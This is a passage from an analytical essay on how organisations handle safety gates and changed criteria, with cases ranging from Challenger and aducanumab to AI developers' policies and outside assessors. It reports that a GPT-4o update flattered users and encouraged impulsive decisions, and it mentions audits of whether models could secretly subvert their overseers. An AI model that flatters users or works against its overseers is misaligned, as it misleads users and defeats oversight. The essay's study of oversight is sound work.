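On a flight that April, gas burned away 0.171 inches of the first ring in a booster's nozzle joint, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The ring never sealed, and gas also burned the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which is meant to stop flights until engineers have solved a problem or have good reason to think it won't recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights.

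Mulloy attributed the failure to the check used to test the seals. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals with compressed air, but at the old pressure the putty in front of the rings could hide a ring that didn't seal. Marshall therefore doubled the pressure. The stronger check also blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through and burned the rings. As technicians raised the pressure in steps, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Both Thiokol and NASA knew that the check could cause damage, but they accepted more burnt rings in exchange for assurance that each ring could seal.

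Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Mulloy that engineers should have stopped trusting the calculation of maximum damage for the joints between segments after a similar calculation failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy replied that the stronger check already covered those joints.

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the chairman later asked why, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January, five days before the launch, Marshall staff marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry an error.

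The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and accepted the risk. Each safe return of the shuttle made it easier to accept slightly more damage next time.

Vaughan and the Commission disagree about how far to blame individuals. The Commission found that managers at Marshall tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards, and the top officials responsible for the launch did not know the constraint existed. Vaughan argues that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the joint was safe. The record gives her some support, because Thiokol's engineers supplied the calculations that justified flying. If she is right, more conscientious managers would not have been enough,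 since conscientious people had taken part in each small step.

The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. That record rules out only failure rates above about 12%, with 95% confidence, and few of those flights had launched in cold weather.

### Proving that a launch is unsafe

The day before the launch, forecasters expected a temperature of 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol had tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back to fill a widening gap. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In flight, a backup ring had to seal within about a sixth of a second to be reliable.

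That evening Thiokol's engineers told Marshall by telephone that the shuttle should not fly with its O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, which might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

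Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then said they had to make a management decision. He asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend the launch. They told NASA that cold was a concern but that the data were inconclusive.

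Lund later explained to the Commission how he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that a booster was ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove it. He realized only days later that the roles had switched.

Thiokol's case against launching did have weaknesses. The 53°F limit was simply the temperature of the coldest flight so far, soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't put a number on his concern when asked. The evidence was inconclusive, as Thiokol's managers said. Under the usual rule, that would have kept the shuttle on the ground, but this time the engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous, so the shuttle was allowed to fly.

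Better use of the existing data would have strengthened the engineers' case. The managers compared the temperatures of only those flights on which rings had been damaged, and these ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no clear pattern. They left out the flights without damage. The Commission later counted all of them:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the rings |
|---|---|---|
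| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a one in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage.

Waiting would have done little harm. In an earlier call that day, Thiokol had suggested delaying until noon or the afternoon. Suppose a delay of a few days would have been a thousandth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. The pass mark is then about 0.1%, so NASA should have launched only if the cold added less than that to the chance of disaster. Nobody on the later call had evidence that the added risk was anywhere near that low. The Commission was surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

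### Aducanumab and the choice of a favourable result

Nobody at Marshall or Thiokol claimed the O-rings were undamaged. But in a drug trial, people can argue about whether the drug failed at all, because there are many ways to divide up the results.

The American company Biogen tested aducanumab, an antibody that clears clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain, in two identical trials of about 1,640 people each with early Alzheimer's disease. The main outcome was how far patients declined over 78 weeks, measured on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. Biogen planned to stop the trials if a check partway through, called a futility check, found that success had become unlikely. The trials failed this check in March 2019, and Biogen stopped both.

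Seven months later Biogen announced that it would apply for approval after all. More patients had finished the 78 weeks before the trials stopped, and with their results included, one trial had succeeded. In that trial, patients on the high dose declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, a slowing of 22%. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did very slightly worse than those on placebo.

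Biogen attributed the two trials' different results to the dose. Partway through the trials, it had changed the rules so that more patients could receive the full dose, and the successful trial had enrolled more of its patients after that change. In the failed trial, results looked better among patients who had received the full dose. Biogen also pointed to a few patients in that trial who had declined unusually fast. These explanations may be correct, but Biogen looked for them after it knew which trial had failed, and a company in that position can nearly always find some group of patients who did well.

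American regulators usually expect two successful trials before approving a drug. If a drug is useless and each trial has a 2.5% chance of passing it, the chance that both will pass it is about one in 1,600. If the company is allowed to explain away one failed trial, the chance of approval rises nearly 80-fold, to 1 − 0.975², or about one in 20.

In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA still approved aducanumab the following June, on a different criterion. Its accelerated procedure lets it approve a drug for a serious disease because of an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and aducanumab clearly removed amyloid. At the panel's meeting, FDA staff had said they were not using amyloid to predict benefit.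 Three of the experts resigned after the approval.

The FDA's reasons deserve some weight. Alzheimer's disease is fatal, no available drug slowed it, and many patients wanted to take the chance. Isakov and colleagues' calculations for cancer drugs also support looser standards for deadly diseases with few treatments. But these are reasons to announce a looser standard before a trial begins, when it would apply to every company's drug. The FDA turned to amyloid only after its advisers had rejected the evidence on patients' decline.

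Biogen gave up aducanumab in January 2024, before finishing the further trial that the FDA had required, so nobody knows whether it works. A related antibody, lecanemab, slowed decline by 27% in a new trial that met its main outcome, which makes the amyloid theory more plausible. Biogen could likewise have treated its explanation as a hypothesis in 2019 and tested it on new patients.

Choosing a favourable measure afterwards is common in medical research, usually on a smaller scale. COMPare, a project run by Ben Goldacre, Henry Drysdale and colleagues at Oxford, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over several weeks in 2015 and 2016. It compared the outcomes that researchers had said they would measure with the ones they reported. Only nine of the 67 trials reported everything correctly. The other 58 left out a total of 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones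 without saying so. COMPare wrote to the journals about these 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that COMPare often relied on the first entry in a public register, which can be vague or out of date. Some of the 357 added outcomes were probably harmless. But COMPare counted a changed outcome as correct if the researchers disclosed it, which would have taken them one sentence. Readers need to know about such changes to interpret the result. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing on any one outcome, and researchers can choose among ten unrelated outcomes, the drug has a 22% chance of passing on at least one.

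### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them and also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through the company's review.

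OpenAI's update passed its automated tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who had the update with those of users on the old version, and the users seemed to like the update. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, in what it informally calls "vibe checks", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release criteria did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the update because the test results were good, despite the staff's vague concerns.

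By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began moving all users back to the old version, which took about a day. It later called the launch decision "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over people's judgment.

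The good A/B test results were poor evidence on this point because people tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model could be expected to do well. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the update on. The A/B test measured the same kind of rating, so the company had in effect tuned the model to part of its own test.

A good A/B result can reassure anyone only if faulty updates are less likely than sound ones to please users. Suppose, using invented rates, that one update in ten has a serious fault of manner, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 31%. Suppose also that 95% of faulty updates please users in the A/B test, because users like flattery, along with 80% of sound ones. The good A/B result then raises the chance of a fault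 further, to 35%.

Experienced testers often feel uneasy about something, and a company that stopped every release for a vague worry would release very little. But it can decide beforehand how to respond to such worries. If two testers say that a model feels wrong, for example, the company could delay the launch for three days while the testers try to work out why and someone builds a test for it. OpenAI's earlier discussions of sycophancy would have suggested where to look.

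Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is impressionistic and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes run a trial with volunteers before release. The following year it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over how the model behaved and described its work, which is at least consistent with that promise.

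### When a change of criterion is honest

Criteria are sometimes wrong, so an organisation needs to be able to change them. If the health service learns that harmless typing mistakes count towards its limit of five dosing errors, it would be foolish to keep rejecting good programs because of them. Four conditions help to tell such a correction from an excuse.

**The service needs new evidence about the criterion itself.** It must have learned something about what the limit measures or how much harm an error does. A program's failure or a rival's launch is not evidence of whether typing mistakes hurt patients. Thiokol's test of a ring with 95 thousandths of an inch missing was real evidence of this sort, because it showed that a ring with some damage could still seal.

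A bad criterion often goes unnoticed until a program fails it. The service can then correct the limit, but the new limit should apply to the next test, on new patients, so that it is set before the result is known. If the service must reclassify old errors, the reviewers should not know which program made each one, and they should review errors from the programs that passed as well as the one that failed.

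If the service publishes its reasons, outsiders can check the argument and hold the service to it when the same argument would count against a program the service likes.

NASA was much less ready to tighten the O-ring limits than to relax them. It treated erosion below the predicted maximum as confirmation of the prediction, but when a ring eroded by nearly twice that maximum, Mulloy attributed it to a special cause and waived the constraint.

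Probability theory supports the last condition. If a person expects tomorrow's evidence to show that a limit is too strict, they already have reason to loosen it today. Honest surprises should therefore sometimes support tightening and sometimes loosening, and cancel out on average. If the two were equally likely, seven changes in a row would all loosen a limit by chance once in 128 times. The exception is an organisation that deliberately starts too strict. It can expect to loosen more often than it tightens, but it should say so at the start.

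### Changed policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have rewritten their own gates several times. Critics tend to read each change as a retreat, which is sometimes unfair.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, lets the company lower its required safeguards after a rival's release, provided that it announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

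OpenAI's clause does fairly well on the test. A rival's release is evidence about the criterion because it changes how much harm one more dangerous model would add. OpenAI also wrote the clause before needing it, and promised to share information supporting its claim to be more protective than the rival.

The critics' strongest reply is that the clause can loosen OpenAI's requirements but never obliges it to tighten them when rivals improve theirs. Several companies with similar clauses could keep lowering their requirements toward those of the least careful one, each staying slightly stricter than the next. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met, possibly while it has a model waiting for release. Its safety group considers the risk from rivals' models whenever OpenAI decides whether safeguards are sufficient. As worded, the duty to announce a change applies only to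 the special clause, so rivals' conduct could also affect an ordinary decision with no announcement.

Anthropic went further by dropping its pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

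Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The health service example shows how strong this argument can be. Launching the dosing program everywhere was worth −5 and refusing was worth 0. But suppose that, if the service refuses, a careless rival may launch a program that has a 10% chance of being dangerous and so is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110. Launching is then the better choice for the service if the chance that its refusal would lead to the rival's launch is above about 4.5%.

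The calculation assumes that the service's launch keeps the rival out. If the rival will launch to its own customers anyway, the service's launch adds a loss of 5 to the rival's 110, and the service should refuse. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on whether its continued work displaces more dangerous work or adds to it. It might displace some, for example by showing customers and governments that safer models are practical, but it might also speed up the race. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and a company has an obvious interest in believing that the displacement is.

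Transformer, a publication about AI policy, titled its 2026 report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. A critic can say that the pledge was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when pausing was hard, and that a promise to pause only from a comfortable lead will seldom apply. Anthropic also had rivals when it made the pledge, so competition in 2026 was no surprise.

Anthropic's change meets the four conditions less well than OpenAI's clause does. Anthropic published its reasons, and openly dropping a pledge it no longer meant to keep was better than keeping it on paper and ignoring it. But its main reason concerns what would happen if it paused, which is not evidence that the old safeguards were stricter than safety required. Anthropic also removed the pledge while its models were improving quickly, so outsiders can't tell how soon it would have applied.

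OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for 11 days in September 2026 while competitors carried on. A developer can evidently withstand a short pause on its own, but this is weak evidence about whether it could withstand a year-long one.

### The Artemis heat shield

NASA faced a choice like the one over the O-rings when its Orion capsule returned from the Moon in 2022 on Artemis I, a flight without a crew. Orion's heat shield is made of blocks of a material called Avcoat, which should char and wear away evenly during re-entry. Instead, pieces of char cracked off in more than 100 places. The capsule stayed cool inside, and NASA said a crew would have been safe, but it had also considered the shuttle safe while its O-rings were burning.

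The next flight, Artemis II, had a heat shield of the same design and was to carry four astronauts. NASA decided to keep the shield and change the re-entry path. On Artemis I, the capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, risen out of the worst heat and come down again. Engineers reproduced these conditions on the ground and found that this path had let gas build up inside the Avcoat until the material cracked, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*. A more direct path would avoid the heating pattern that had caused the cracking, but make the ride somewhat less comfortable and the landing less accurate.

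Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield engineer, was not convinced and accused NASA of "playing Russian roulette" with the crew.

NASA's decision meets most of the conditions. Engineers had found a cause and reproduced it, so they had new evidence about when char loss happens. They had explained the cause and the decision publicly in December 2024, more than a year before the flight. NASA also tightened the limits on the flight by restricting how far Orion could fly through the atmosphere, which amounts to giving a failed system a narrower job. It accepted the old design only temporarily. The Vanguard USA's *NASA* (2026) reports that shields from Artemis III onwards have more uniform and more permeable Avcoat, so that gas can escape. Before the Challenger accident, by contrast, managers at NASA and Thiokol never recommended redesigning the booster joint or grounding the shuttle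 until it was fixed.

Ground tests could heat samples of Avcoat but not a whole shield returning from the Moon, so the first full test of the new reentry path had people on board. NASA could have flown it without a crew first, but that would have meant a long delay and another very expensive rocket. Camarda's objection was strongest here, because the astronauts would bear the risk if the engineers had misunderstood the cause.

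Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 and landed safely in the Pacific on 10 April. After the first inspections, NASA (2026) reported that char loss from the heat shield was much reduced in the number and size of pieces, in line with the ground tests. According to The Vanguard USA, engineers later counted nine spots of lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I. In October NASA (2026) said further analysis had confirmed that the shield performed as expected.

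The safe landing by itself proves very little, because one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95% at the usual level of confidence. The nine spots are much better evidence. NASA had predicted from its theory of the cause that the new path would greatly reduce the damage, and the damage fell to less than a tenth of what it had been. A wrong theory would probably not have predicted that. The result supports using the same shield on the same path, though one flight can't show how much the damage varies from one shield to the next.

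Artemis III won't test whether the new heat shield, made of more permeable Avcoat, can withstand a return from the Moon. WFTV's *Artemis II data analysis underway as NASA eyes next moon mission* (2026) reports that the mission is to practise docking in low Earth orbit, and a capsule returning from there enters the atmosphere much more slowly. Unless NASA adds an uncrewed flight, the new shield will make its first return from the Moon with astronauts aboard.

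## Who decides at the gate

The manager who wanted the online shop's refund program running by Christmas may well have chosen the program himself. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw tested how having made an earlier choice affects a person's next decision. He asked 240 business students to act as the financial officer of a company with falling earnings. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research, while the others read that an earlier officer had made the choice. All the students then learned how the funded division had done over the next five years, and split another $20 million between the two divisions.

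Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it $13.1 million on average. Students gave the division $9.4 million when someone else had made the same bad choice, and those whose division had done well gave it no more than $9.4 million. Staw attributed this to self-justification, because cutting the money would have meant admitting that the first choice was wrong.

Even without pride at stake, a builder can be lenient because it started out more confident that the system was safe. After a dosing program fails its gate, the health service, which started from a 5% chance of danger, should raise its estimate to 30%, above the 17% limit for running another pilot. A developer who started from 1% should raise it to only about 7.5%, and so would run the pilot even though both had updated correctly.

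The effect doesn't appear everywhere. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues ran seven comparisons with 365 people in 1993, including repeats of Staw's design, and found little sign of it. There is some evidence from real firms, though. Staw and colleagues followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks acknowledged more of their bad loans after senior managers had left. But new managers also have a motive to declare losses early, since those losses count against their predecessors.

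### A stopping rule or a fresh decision-maker

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin looked for ways to keep managers from sticking with failing products. In their experiments, managers decided to launch a new product, received results showing that it was failing, and then chose whether to withdraw it. They often kept it, and giving them better information did little to help. Committing them to a stopping rule before the launch did help, as did giving the later decision to somebody new.

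A stopping rule lets the people who know the system best set the standard while they are still neutral about the result. But if the manager applying the rule wants to go ahead, they can redefine what counts as a failure. A new decision-maker has no earlier choice to defend but usually understands the system less well.

The health service's pilot plan was worth +69 if the service acted on every alarm and +29 if it ignored half of them. A newcomer who acts on every alarm they understand, but understands only five in eight, would stop half of all dangerous programs, and the plan would be worth +39. The newcomer does better than the lenient builder, who ignores half of the alarms, as long as they understand more than half. Having the experts write the rule and the newcomer apply it would be better still.

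An outside official who worries about blame will be too strict. The public will blame an official who approves a dangerous drug, but patients who die waiting for a good one rarely know whom to blame. A developer who bears little of the harm, on the other hand, will be too lenient. Calculating the pass mark from the benefits and losses to everyone limits both errors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees carry out many of the checks on its behalf. It has too few engineers to do every check itself, and the manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft better.

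Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. In the first design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, after which a single faulty sensor could activate it.

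The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA test-flight staff knew of the change to MCAS, but the FAA's certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. The training officials had the weaker version in mind when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the FAA had in effect approved a system that Boeing had already replaced.

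On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, the flight-control software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that without a software fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing another 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

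Some Boeing employees checked the company's product on behalf of the FAA, while Boeing set their pay. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a committee of the House of Representatives later published, 39% of these employees said they had perceived undue pressure.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's input, and about later changes to it. The FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who do checks on its behalf, and the law forbids their managers to interfere. The FAA must itself review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the checks on a new kind of critical system. In 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's new arrangements made retaliation against these employees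 harder but still possible, for instance through decisions about pay.

### Deciding inside an AI company

AI developers make most of their gate decisions themselves. The chief executive decided under OpenAI's first framework, and the board could overrule him, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). A chief executive can decide quickly and see every part of the company, but is also responsible for its revenue and its race with competitors.

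An internal safety group has more time to study the evidence, but its members work for the company that makes the model. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that decisions about moving a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership, and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions must go to the group or the committee.

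The committee has more power than that wording suggests. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitors the restructuring, writes in its *Update* (2026) that the most important one requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. The agreements also confirm that the committee can halt a release. However, its members are part-time directors, and they can halt only the releases they are told about.

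Other developers also refer hard cases to more senior decision-makers. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, reports that Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors. Google DeepMind named several internal councils that could review its response when a model reached an alert threshold.

A second company can share the decision too. In 2023 OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve any model above a certain capability before either company deployed it. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The board had no way to stop either company from deploying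 a model without its approval.

### Three vetoes over a training run

OpenAI proposed stronger internal checks on 28 September 2026, during its 11-day halt in training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would form a full safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star".

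*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its case, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

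Giving every reviewer a veto may be too strict, depending on the stakes. Suppose 5% of runs are dangerous, and each of three reviewers objects to 80% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, independently of the others. As before, stopping a safe run loses 100.

| Rule for stopping a run | Safe runs stopped | Dangerous runs let through | Average loss if danger costs 2,000 | Average loss if danger costs 20,000 |
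|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides alone | 10% | 20% | 30 | 210 |
| Two of the three must object | 3% | 10% | 13 | 107 |
| Any one of the three can veto | 27% | 0.8% | 27 | 34 |

A majority vote is best with the smaller loss, but individual vetoes are much better with the larger one, even though they stop more than a quarter of the safe runs. OpenAI's choice makes sense if it thinks a bad training run could do enormous harm.

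The reviewers all read the same safety case, so they can share a blind spot, just as successive gates can. With individual vetoes and the larger harm, the average loss rises from 34 to about 176 if 15% of dangerous runs leave no trace in the documents. The dissent report might help if its writer can look beyond the evidence the training team selected.

The reviewers also share an employer, and some may share a chain of command. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president in charge of both research and safety. Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems, reported to her. If both reviewed a case, Jain would have to be willing to veto a run that her boss supported. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* quotes Mark Chen,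 the chief research officer, defending integration on the grounds that it gives safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions. Both effects are plausible. Safety staff who join early can prevent faults, but they also help build the system they later review.

OpenAI's guidelines contain several measures against this problem. The leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case, and for any incident, in their performance reviews. The Safety and Security Committee can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, so nobody has to make an unpopular decision. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so they don't give anyone a veto at the later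 gates. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it published them.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he quit, doubts that more rules will be enough. According to The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the culture and says rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. A leader with a veto still has to read the case carefully and be willing to annoy colleagues who are waiting for the run to start.

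### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic promised to bring in independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi reproduces most of the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
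| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with eight more intended in early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

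Depending on the study, the assessors can see unreleased models, saved versions from partway through training, training data, monitoring records and source code, and can question some of the researchers. Apollo, for example, will use this access to check whether training gave the model a reason to subvert its overseers, which no test of the final version can show directly.

The assessors can publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information. In Apollo's case, OpenAI can remove evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

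The published terms cover access and publication, but do not let an assessor stop a training run or a release. An assessor who finds a serious fault can tell OpenAI and later the public, but must rely on someone with a veto to stop the run or release.

Critics mostly object that this isn't the access Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about their own manager might not contact Apollo at all.

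OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly walking back. The three have their own dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support them on this point. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

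thezvi welcomes the four studies but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to examine internal incidents and got a narrower task. The 737 MAX shows why this omission matters. The FAA needed to know that MCAS had changed after the documents describing it, and a technical study of the documented version would not have told it.

### What Anthropic did

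Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR a month earlier, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined cuts, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what was cut.

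This is much closer to the September promise than OpenAI's agreements are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. METR can also report on the company's practices, a subject that OpenAI's four studies don't cover. Anthropic's other assessors have much less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

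Anthropic compares the scheme to the way bank regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, he argues, and METR's six will struggle just to keep up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

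METR has shown that it will publish an unwelcome conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI doing AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose questions were too coarse. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the group takes no payment for this work, though developers have given it free access to models. It therefore has less to lose than a paid auditor, but a developer that disliked its findings could still withdraw that access.

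The May review came out about three months after the report it criticised. To work as part of a gate, a review has to come before the decision, and the people deciding have to answer it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI, an auditing institute launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. With a common scale, readers could at least tell whether "independently assessed" meant six weeks with selected files or a permanent office.

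### Which authorities can stop a release

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for them. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission will often act after the release. It also has little power over a model that an American company uses only in-house.

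Regulators can sometimes use older laws to halt a deployment. In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks until OpenAI made changes. The authority acted on privacy grounds and would have needed similar grounds to act against a model that was good at hacking.

China comes closer to having a legal gate before release. Since 2023, before companies offer the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion, they have had to pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. The rules mostly cover the content the service produces, so passing is little evidence that a model would stay within its sandbox.

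California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, one of the laws that OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own policy. The act doesn't let the state block a release. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could in principle lead to a court order restricting the company, but a lawsuit is a slow way to stop an imminent release.

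The US and British governments test models under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary. Engadget wrote that the US government had "approved" GPT-5.6 before its release in July 2026. Under a voluntary agreement, such an approval isn't a licence, and a poor result wouldn't by itself make a release illegal, though a company that depends on government goodwill may find a poor result hard to ignore. The White House Accord, under which OpenAI and others agreed to independent assessments, is also voluntary.

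A public authority can therefore stop some systems after their release, but the developer makes the final decision at most of the gates before a release in Europe or America.

### When one developer holds and another doesn't

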